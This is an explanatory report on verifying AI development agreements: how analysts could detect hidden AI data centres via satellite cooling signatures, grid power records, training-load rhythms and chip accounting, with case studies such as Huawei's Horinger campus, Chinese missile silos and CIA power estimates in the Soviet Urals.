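Detection should become harder below about 5 to 10 MW, because cooling towers make economic sense only above that size. A 10 MW data hall can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore looks odd. At 1 MW the operator would normally use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals and hotels also have. At 0.1 MW the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary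 air conditioning. Cooling towers are a weaker sign of a data hall if it is part of a much larger industrial building, where such towers are common.

The test is weak evidence for a reliable 10 MW limit. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure rests on a single analysis, and four missed sites are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail. A perfect score in a small sample doesn't rule out misses either. A program that finds 30 out of 30 sites, for example, could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Also, nobody in the test was trying to hide a site from the program.

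Searching a whole country is even harder than classifying a known building. If a program checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, an analyst would have to work through 1,000 false alarms to find perhaps one or two hidden sites. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that daylight images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news, databases and social media posts, and only then buys detailed images. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

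Knowledge of data centres in China is especially patchy. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 of them, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Earlier published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15, even though these data centres are mostly commercial and their owners want customers. An unlisted site in China is therefore not necessarily secret.

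### What the Horinger study needed besides images

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a large Chinese site when nobody is hiding it. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, using commercial satellite images and public documents.

The images showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on land where villages had stood. The northern zone had little cooling equipment: one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had none visible. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded that zone. This left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in the south and two in the west. Cottier and Bye used the cooling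 model to estimate their combined IT power capacity at 286 MW.

Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. In one image, there was what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts" around them. Satellite cameras can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. The fourth building looked finished but idle in August. Epoch AI estimated that it would start operating in December, based partly on a local government notice about its completion from around 23 September.

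The buildings could support 286 MW, but less than that is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a record of the campus by date, gives 170 MW for the three working buildings and projects 216 MW once the fourth is working. The 216 MW is about 76% of capacity because Epoch AI applied a reported occupancy rate for server racks across the Horinger New Area. Empty racks don't change a hall's roof, so the roof doesn't show how much of the capacity is in use.

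Estimating the number of chips required still more outside information. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggested that much of the campus was for AI. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips reach a data centre four months after they are sold. They estimated that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Using Huawei's performance figures, they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000, an almost fourfold range even though the site is openly advertised.

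On a closed base, some of these steps would work as before and others would have nothing to draw on.

| Step | What the analysts used at Horinger | At a closed military base |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | An official ceremony, press reports and a survey of known data-centre regions | No announcement, so the analyst needs a tip or a wide search |
| Dating the construction | Satellite images | Little change above ground |
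| Estimating power capacity | Number, type and size of cooling units | Works if the equipment is visible |
| Checking for operation | Vapour, moving fans, parked cars | Vapour and fans still help, but cars are normal on a base |
| Establishing that the site is for AI | Huawei's server documents and the density of cooling | Only the cooling remains |
| Estimating how full the halls are | A reported regional occupancy rate | No figure |
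| Identifying the chips | The owner's name, chip sales and performance data | Uncertain, because the owner of the chips may be unknown |

Not knowing which chips a site uses would alone make the estimate much vaguer. Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, because Huawei's chips are relatively inefficient. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, work out at about 0.85 kilowatts. An analyst who measured 286 MW on a base without knowing which chips it used could therefore be looking at roughly 136,000 H100-equivalents or at 336,000, before allowing for errors in the cooling model or for empty racks.

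### What the fence adds

A data centre on a military base is harder to identify from permit documents or from pictures taken nearby. Developers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for backup generators, and the application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the site's address and owner, and even building plans. Foreign analysts would be unlikely to see such documents for a secret Chinese base. They also could not count on photographs from neighbours or drone footage, which Epoch AI sometimes uses to work out whether a site is running.

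Photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane flying low over xAI's Colossus site in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra ones. A military could refuse such a flight over its own site, but a good satellite image would also have shown the turbines. Closing the airspace would therefore have hidden some detail and reduced public pressure, but it would not have hidden the turbines from a foreign state.

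Fences, guards, night deliveries and digging have an innocent explanation on a military base. Generators and a strong grid connection are also normal there, as are missile batteries and rings of checkpoints, which would attract attention at an ordinary cloud company's site.

A large cluster on a military base may be more likely to attract an analyst's attention than the same cluster in a commercial data-centre park, where it would be one large hall among dozens. Foreign intelligence services already watch bases, and a country has far fewer bases than large buildings, so false alarms are less of a problem than in a nationwide search. The cluster's cooling could also stand out, because barracks and hangars don't need 100 MW of it. The base still makes it harder to find out what the cluster is for.

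### The missile silos of 2021

China's missile fields are a good test of whether remoteness and military control can hide large-scale construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes at least 16 silos under construction at a training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. In June 2021, independent researchers found a much larger field in western China. The following month, the Federation's analysts found another with more than 100 suspected silos. All of them used commercial images and needed no security clearance. The builders had hidden the holes under domes, but the domes had the same shape and stood at regular intervals across open desert.

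In the political science site Good Authority, Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg note that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, all but confirmed the discovery of the silos on Twitter. They think the command had probably known about the silos for a long time and kept quiet to protect its sources. If so, the date when the public learns of a site is a poor guide to when a rival government does.

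China may not have tried hard to hide its missile silo fields. Some analysts suggested that it wanted outsiders to see them, perhaps to leave the United States guessing which silos held missiles. The case therefore shows that closed land doesn't prevent discovery, but not how well a determined effort to hide the fields would have worked. Silos are also easier to interpret than data centres, because analysts who recognise one know roughly what it is for.

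### Under the sea

A data centre can be built where cameras cannot see it, unlike a missile silo, which has to open to the sky. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed. Seawater carries the heat away, so an underwater data centre does not need cooling towers or chillers.

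Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, far more than any existing underwater data centre uses. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial sites, and its newest, which is only partly underwater, was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Reaching 150 to 200 MW would take 75 to 100 capsules at 2 MW each, and nobody has independently verified that a single underwater capsule has run at 2 MW.

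Once such a cluster was running, satellites would probably miss it. The warming of the sea depends on how quickly fresh water flows past:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues considered a case unfavourable to the operator, in which 200 MW of heat is released across only 100 metres and mixed through only 10 metres of depth. A current of about 0.17 metres per second would still limit the rise in water temperature to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that.

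Listening for a data centre's transformers works a little better. They hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a floating listening device might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Placing the device would usually mean entering the observed state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so an analyst would still have to identify the source.

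Building the underwater cluster would be far more conspicuous. Its pressure hulls would take the same skill to make as those of full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build, and those countries' main shipyards are well known. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables the cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop doing so.

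Repairs would create further activity. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Microsoft's sealed servers failed at an eighth of the rate of servers on land, but Teague and colleagues don't expect a similar improvement in the optical connections between chips, which technicians often fix by hand. The operator would have to keep sending ships or install a lot of spare equipment.

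Teague and colleagues conclude that outsiders are much more likely to detect an underwater data centre while it is being built or maintained than while it is running. Cables laid before anyone was looking may leave nothing to notice later. A navy could help by closing the surrounding waters, and a shipyard could explain the extra hulls as submarine production. But rivals watch submarine yards closely, and a sudden rise in output would worry them even if they did not suspect a data centre.

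### Under the ground

Teague and colleagues consider a data centre easier to conceal underground or in a disguised industrial building than on the seabed. Technicians can walk in and repair the machines, and excavation can pass for mining or civil engineering. This comparison is their judgement, and they do not support it with calculations like those they made for the sea.

An observer with satellite images might still see the excavation for an underground data centre without knowing its purpose. At 2,000 square metres for every 10 MW, a 150 MW cluster needs about 30,000 square metres of floor. With ceilings six metres high, the builders would remove about 180,000 cubic metres of rock, before adding tunnels or space for equipment. Broken rock takes up perhaps half as much space again, so this is around 18,000 loads for a truck that carries 15 cubic metres. Satellites can photograph the heaps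 and the new roads. Near Jilantai, the Federation of American Scientists also saw that China was building tunnels, but could only suggest that they might conceal missile launchers or loading work.

The heat also has to come out somewhere. Removing 150 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 3.6 cubic metres per second, the flow of a small river. The site would need a large source of water and somewhere to discharge it, or cooling towers above ground. Fresh air, generator exhaust and the [electricity supply](#) raise similar problems.

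An underground site is therefore hard to hide completely, but analysts who can't count its cooling units lose the best public method of estimating its size.

The largest current subject of such speculation is a military complex about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. AsiaNews (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, describes a tightly guarded construction site of about 1,500 acres (600 hectares) where drones and photography are banned. US officials believe it will be a wartime command centre with bunkers for China's leaders.

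Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests another possible use for the complex. His article *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, first published in the China-Russia Report newsletter, argues that the site could hide a huge data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The site is large enough, shows signs of underground construction, and has a military purpose that would explain the security. Webster adds that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.

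There is no public evidence for this, as Webster acknowledges after what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. The argument shows only that the site would be suitable. China would try to hide any evidence, as Webster points out, so finding none is only weak evidence either way.

The suggestion about the lake looks doubtful, because lake cooling would remove the towers from view but could warm the water enough for a thermal satellite to measure. Teague and colleagues calculated that releasing 150 MW of heat into calm fresh water could warm it by about 0.7°C, and by about 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Their example assumed water 35 metres deep, and a shallower lake would generally warm more. Repeated thermal images of the lake and a search for large new substations would be a better test of Webster's idea than the size of the complex.

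### Data centres on American bases

The United States is openly inviting companies to build AI data centres on military land. In October 2025 the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reports that the leases could last up to 50 years. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, all with a history of nuclear work, for similar projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

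The Army has gone further with two projects. According to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's summary of Financial Times reporting, in March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay the full cost of about $2 billion per project, and the Army would receive computing power in return for the land. It plans to open the Fort Bliss site in the 2027 fiscal year and the Dugway site in 2029.

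More military sites may host data centres. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that in November the Army offered land on nine bases for power plants and data centres, with bids due by 18 January 2027. The Army will reject proposals for a data centre without a power plant. However, Miller announced in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that no company would bid for the land offered at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee.

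These projects are poor examples of concealment. The government has published the names of the bases, and reporters have reported the companies involved, the acreage and the planned opening dates. A Chinese analyst therefore knows where to point a satellite before construction starts.

What happens inside may be much less clear. The Army wants campuses that combine commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data. Images of Fort Bliss wouldn't show how the computing was split between Carlyle's customers and the Army. As such campuses become common, a new data hall on an American base will also become weaker evidence of a secret project. China could create the same ambiguity by letting commercial operators build on its bases, without having to put anything underground.

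## What changes when the state owns the power company?

A data hall on a military base usually gets its electricity from a public grid outside the fence, and the company that runs the grid measures that supply. Within a country, those measurements are among the best ways to find hidden AI chips. A foreign observer can use few of them if the state hiding the chips also owns the grid.

### Why AI chips stand out on a meter

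Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how small a group of undeclared chips an American inspector could find from electricity records. The smallest case is 16 H100s, the largest cluster that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, would leave unregistered. In practice each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling:

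16 chips × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

An average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so 16 chips use as much electricity as about 20 homes and couldn't run on an ordinary residential connection. The same electricity use would be much weaker evidence at a business, because about 943,000 American commercial buildings draw more than 25 kilowatts on average.

The pattern of demand says more. Utilities describe it with the load factor:

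load factor = average demand ÷ highest demand

A typical business that closes at night has a load factor (its average load divided by its peak load) of about 0.5, while chips that train a model day and night have one close to 1. Of 796 buildings with measured loads of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Most of the 796 belonged to universities and public bodies, so steady loads may be more common among factories.

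An operator might instead place the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that this host must use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, since a larger share would be noticeable. This makes big projects hard to hide. Parshall's example is a training run of 10^27 FLOP that takes about two years, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods.

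chips needed = 10^27 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 40% × 740 days in seconds) ≈ 20,000

The chip speed is about twice the figure used earlier for an H100 because Parshall assumes less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. The 20,000 chips would draw 32 MW, so the industrial site hosting them would have to average about 160 MW. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much power. They are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and chip factories, and inspectors could visit every one.

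The five-to-one rule overstates what an inspector can detect. Parshall added simulated AI loads to real meter records and applied a very simple test that flagged any meter whose monthly energy rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. When the host's load was one to five times the AI load, the test missed 17 to 26% of the AI loads. Better methods should miss fewer, but Parshall has not measured how many fewer.

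### Readings that have to add up

A utility measures electricity at its substations and often on the feeders, the local lines that leave them, as well as at each customer's meter. Energy that enters a feeder has to go somewhere, which allows a check called an energy balance:

unexplained load = energy entering the feeder − energy on customers' meters − expected losses in wires and transformers

Someone who bypasses a meter lowers the second figure but not the first, so the stolen electricity remains in the result.

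Parshall tested this method on the campus network of the California Institute of Technology. At a substation meter carrying about 1 MW, the 26-kilowatt jump from switching on 16 chips was often lost among ordinary daytime changes. When Parshall subtracted the metered buildings' load, the jump was five to seven times the typical variation in what remained, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times the day's largest ordinary change, even with readings averaged over a minute or two. The test was also easy because the campus meters report every second. A utility feeder may serve more than a thousand customers whose meters report every 15 minutes or every hour, and Parshall found no published measurement of how small a hidden load the method can find on such a feeder.

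The best real case comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records of seized equipment that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips, and that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 points on its network with the customer meters below them. It then sent crews to the sections where the figures did not match, and theft fell by more than 80%.

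The energy balance explains only part of the fall in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro did not begin adding feeder data until October 2014. Much of the earlier decline came from new customer meters and analysis of their readings. An energy balance also finds only electricity that no customer meter records. Chips that run behind a host's meter add the same amount to the feeder total and the customer total, so the balance does not detect them.

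The provincial government owns BC Hydro and wanted to find the growers, so public ownership did not hinder the search.

### Telling training from other loads

A large, steady load may come from cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official US count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some as large as 500 MW. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a finer signal that would identify training.

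During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again. The cycle takes about a second, and power use falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. A data centre that answers users' questions has no regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The rhythm of training drifts, since every step waits for the slowest chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called Viterbi tracking from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

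score = average over all frames of (strength of the chosen frequency compared with the others − penalty for moving away from the previous frequency)

Training produces one strong frequency that moves slowly, so some path scores well. Random fluctuations rarely line up in this way.

In simulations, the tracker found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run. Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one often worked. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a day of monitoring still exposed 87% of those runs. The disguise also meant that a small test model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

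These figures come from a model of a data centre, not from measurements at a real one. The tracker detects the rhythm rather than training, so other computing could trigger it. An operator might also install equipment to smooth the data centre's demand for the sake of the grid, and this could remove the rhythm before it reached the meter.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, but a utility usually stores only one every 15 minutes for a commercial customer, so stolen billing records would not show the training rhythm. Parshall could sometimes detect a slower training rhythm further up the network, but mostly lost it when the load was spread evenly over a feeder's three wires. False alarms would also be a serious problem in a national search, because one a day on each of America's 200,000 or so feeders would add up to six million a month.

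Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier installs and owns the meter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less optimistic about using power readings to check a well-resourced state. They think classifying a data centre's work from these readings is likely to be difficult, though temporary access to the operator's code would help. To locate computing power, they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

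### When the owner of the meters is hiding the load

Parshall limits the conclusion to "the domestic case where measurements from the grid and customer meters are trusted". A foreign observer of a state-owned grid has much less reason to trust those measurements.

| Evidence | Inspector with trusted meters | Foreign observer of a state-owned grid |
|---|---|---|
| Customer meters and bills | Can reveal steady loads of about 26 kW | Unavailable unless stolen, and possibly false |
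| Energy balance | Finds loads that no meter records | Needs readings that all come from the same owner |
| Fast meter at the site | Separates training from most other computing | No access |
| Connection records | Name the customer and the capacity | Secret, or in another customer's name |
| Published statistics | A check on the other records | Too coarse to show one site |
| Power lines and substations | Show how much power could reach the site | Still visible above ground |
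| Fuel deliveries | Show how much a power station burns | Partly visible |
| Heat | Shows that equipment is running | Still visible at exposed cooling equipment |

State ownership weakens the energy balance most. The method is strong because a cheat has to falsify several independent readings consistently, but on a state-owned grid the readings are not independent. The state could record a secret load as an ordinary factory, and every total would still be correct.

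The load probably has to appear somewhere in the utility's accounts, because its engineers look for missing electricity. According to a Chinese patent that Parshall cites, State Grid, the largest Chinese grid company, singles out any local transformer area whose monthly losses exceed 7%. A large load with no customer would register as a loss and make staff curious. A foreign intelligence service that stole the accounts could therefore compare them with satellite images. A record of a smelter paying for 150 MW would look suspicious if the images showed no smelter at that address.

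Power lines are harder to falsify, but they show capacity, not use. The power that a three-phase line carries is approximately:

power = 1.73 × voltage × current

An analyst can use images of a power line to estimate its voltage from the height of the towers and the length of the insulators, but can't measure the current that way. At 600 amperes, a 110-kilovolt line would deliver about 114 MW and a 220-kilovolt line about 229 MW. Important sites usually have spare lines, so adding up the lines' capacities gives an upper limit that may be far above actual use. Underground cables would hide the route, although their trenches would be visible during construction.

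### Who runs China's grid

According to Chambers' energy-law guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), three state-owned companies build and run China's transmission network, each in its own area: State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power. China Southern supplies five provinces and regions in the south, according to China Daily's *China Southern Power Grid (CSG)* (2019). Inner Mongolia Power belongs to the regional government and serves the western part of the region, where Huawei has a campus at Horinger.

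The central government owns the two larger companies through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, and people move between the companies and the commission. In October 2025 State Grid's general manager, Pang Xiaogang, became a deputy head of the commission (Guo 2025, *State Grid GM Is Named Deputy Head of China's SASAC*). Pang began his career at China Southern Power Grid.

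The grid companies do not generate most of China's electricity. Gao, Wang and Li (2026) explain in the guide's chapter on China that a 2002 reform split the old State Power Corporation into separate generating and grid businesses. A secret project on the grid would therefore leave records in more than one company. A spy would have more places to look, but an observer couldn't treat the main generating companies as an independent source, because the state owns them too.

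China publishes a lot of electricity data, but only in large totals. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes annual figures for national generation, and the National Energy Administration publishes monthly figures for consumption by broad sectors such as industry, services and households. A site with 100,000 H100s that drew 150 MW all year would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours. China generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so the site would add about 0.01% to the national figure. In a province that used 300 terawatt-hours, it would add about 0.4%, which ordinary growth could easily hide.

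The United States publishes far more than China does. Its power plants report their generation every month, and Parshall could estimate the number of possible industrial hosts from named factories, federal surveys and plant records. A Chinese analyst could repeat much of that work from public files, which an American analyst could not do for China. Publicly owned power companies in the United States have not always been so open. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, supplied electricity to the secret uranium plants at Oak Ridge during the Second World War.

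China has used its control of the grid to search for hidden computers. In June 2021, Sichuan province gave local officials two days to close 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines that State Grid's provincial branch had identified. In September, the national planning agency ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. But mining continued. According to data from Cambridge researchers, cited by Parshall, China had 22.3% of the computing power behind Bitcoin that month, up from almost none in August. The researchers took this as evidence of significant underground mining.

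Some cryptocurrency mines may have escaped notice, and local officials may have tolerated others. Even a state that owns the electricity meters can fail to find or close every private computing cluster. Outsiders could tell that mining had survived only from the records of international mining pools, which show where their members connect from. A secret AI training run would leave no such record abroad.

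### Electricity made on site

A state could also generate the electricity beside the data centre and keep it off the public grid. Parshall leaves this case for later work. The arrangement is practical, since China's 2021 order against cryptocurrency mining specifically banned direct supply from small hydroelectric plants.

Generating power on site removes the large transmission line and the grid company's records, but most power stations need fuel. A coal plant supplying 150 MW would burn more than 1,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill about 15 railway wagons. Diesel generators would need roughly 900,000 litres a day, or about 30 road tankers. Satellites can photograph trains, coal heaps and queues of lorries. Natural gas is less conspicuous because it can arrive through a buried pipeline, although the pipeline company would have records of supplying about 600,000 cubic metres a day. In China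 the main pipeline company is also state-owned.

Solar panels need no deliveries. To average 150 MW they might have to cover 15 square kilometres, with large batteries for the night. The panels would be obvious from above, but northern China has many solar farms, and an image does not show who uses their electricity.

Small nuclear reactors would be the hardest power source to detect from fuel deliveries. Ship reactors are a guide to their size, because they must be compact and run for years between refuellings. Russia's floating power station, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, has two reactors derived from those on the country's nuclear icebreakers. Together they can supply up to 70 MW, enough for about 50,000 H100s. A state with a nuclear navy would already have engineers, guards and secure fuel supplies for such a plant, but it would have to divert them from work that rival intelligence services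 watch closely.

Generating electricity on site also increases the heat the site gives off. A reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and the chips then turn that electricity back into heat. A 150 MW data centre with its own reactor would therefore release about 450 MW of heat, three times as much as one supplied from elsewhere. The total would be about 270 MW with an efficient gas plant.

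About half of the fifty American industrial sites that could host Parshall's 32 MW project already have large generators of their own. Such a site could free electricity for the project by cutting its industrial output or selling less power to the grid, but in the United States either change would show up in meter readings, monthly generation reports or production figures. Under state ownership, a government hiding the project would also control those records.

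### A photograph in a Soviet magazine

*The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the CIA estimated the power supply of secret sites in the Urals. The Soviet state owned the grid and treated electricity in the region as a classified subject, censoring articles about it and restricting travel. The sites included a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and a third site whose purpose the CIA did not know. The agency wanted to know how much power they used because an enrichment plant's output rises in direct proportion to its electricity use.

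In August 1958, Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had worked for the electricity company Boston Edison, found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the popular magazine *Ogonyok*. A diagram of power stations and lines ran across one wall. Soviet censors had covered the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

Reeves first matched the pattern of lines around one large station to a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. Published reports said that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, which let him identify the next part of the board. He then counted the symbols that seemed to represent generators. One station had eight and another had five, the same numbers that a British delegation had seen on a visit in 1957.

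Reeves spent months on the rest, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, as well as reports from returned prisoners of war, ground photographs and pictures from camera balloons. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of one line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead. A balloon picture later showed that the line also bypassed the nearest industrial city. The power station therefore existed to supply the two secret sites.

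In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. Three months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and a detailed study of the pictures showed that the estimate was only about 10% too high. Reeves had worked out how power flowed through the whole network. Using only the capacity of the lines to the site would have given a less accurate estimate, because the seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines could have carried nearly 1,500 MW at 600 amperes each.

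The case shows that an outsider can sometimes measure a secret load without meter readings. It is less encouraging for someone looking for an AI project, because the enrichment plant was so large. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a CIA study of satellite photographs, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant used around 15% of it. A site with 100,000 H100s would be closer in load to the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, for which Reeves estimated 150 MW. That estimate had a 30% margin of error, twice that for the enrichment plant, and clouds prevented a check by U-2.

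Reeves also knew where to look, since the CIA already suspected all three sites. Today's analysts have much better images and can follow a line from tower to tower across a whole province, which Reeves could not do. But a huge substation far from any city had few possible explanations in the Urals, while in China it might serve a solar farm, a smelter or one of more than a thousand data centres. A correct power figure would also be less useful than in 1959, when analysts could use it to estimate directly how much uranium the plant could enrich. For an AI site, they could use it to estimate roughly how many chips there are, but not what the chips are computing.

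## Can state-backed chip factories defeat a count of the world's AI chips?

Every hidden AI project needs chips, and somebody has to make them. Analysts can therefore look for such projects without searching for a building at all. In chip accounting, they compare the number of AI chips made with the number whose owner or location they know:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips with a known owner − chips worn out or scrapped

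A hidden project can be no larger than the number of unaccounted-for chips allows, however well the state has disguised the site.

### Why count chips instead of searching for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips mainly because of distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together over long-distance links. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, and satellite searches start to be unreliable below 10 MW. Splitting the run might raise its cost by 30%, in Scher and Thiergart's illustration, but a government could afford that.

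A search for data centres would also find mostly ones that do other work, because more than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some of them run governments' classified networks, and few states would let foreigners inspect those. Chips are easier to track from manufacture, since fewer than 20 factories make the relevant ones. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the construction of data centres.

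The plan assumes an agreement that lets inspectors watch the factories. Without one, a foreign observer has to work out the count from company accounts, analysts' estimates, leaks and customs records. That works well for chips made by companies that publish their sales, but much less well for chips made in China.

### About a million missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten applied the method to figures from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million had gone to China, and 3.36 million belonged to other owners, including small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unexplained.

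They describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The difference matters because a newer Nvidia chip can count as several H100s, while a Chinese chip can count as far less than one.

A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are missing, so a million H100-equivalents is a rough upper limit on its size. The limit is very high. A cluster that large would draw about 1.4 gigawatts and could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, while the 20,000 chips in Parshall's example would take about two years. The missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners, so a hidden project would have to gather them in one place or link them.

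For a state project in China, however, the limit may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. A government that could order a cloud company to lend it chips could use ones that analysts had already accounted for. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest how many such chips there are. China had bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally, smuggled in about 452,000 and made about 904,000, for a total of about 1.8 million. Chinese companies could rent roughly another million abroad, but a secret project would probably avoid those chips because their foreign owners could see who was using them and how heavily.

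The number of missing chips is also likely to grow with the total. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia alone would make 23 million H100-equivalents that year, more than the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. If analysts again could not account for 5% of the chips, the number missing would more than double. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has a newer breakdown by country from October 2026, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This breakdown narrows down where the chips are but does not show who has them.

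### Smuggled chips

The world total includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia reports their sale, but it lists them under the wrong owner. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

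Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for what the allegations might have got wrong or missed:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

Nobody knows the last number, so Epoch AI had to guess it, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its middle guess was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

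Epoch AI also estimated the size of the market inside China, where reselling such chips is legal:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips each dealer sells ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through dealers

Reporters found dozens of dealers in 2024, some selling a few chips and others thousands. An estimate based on their reports had a median of about 700,000. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

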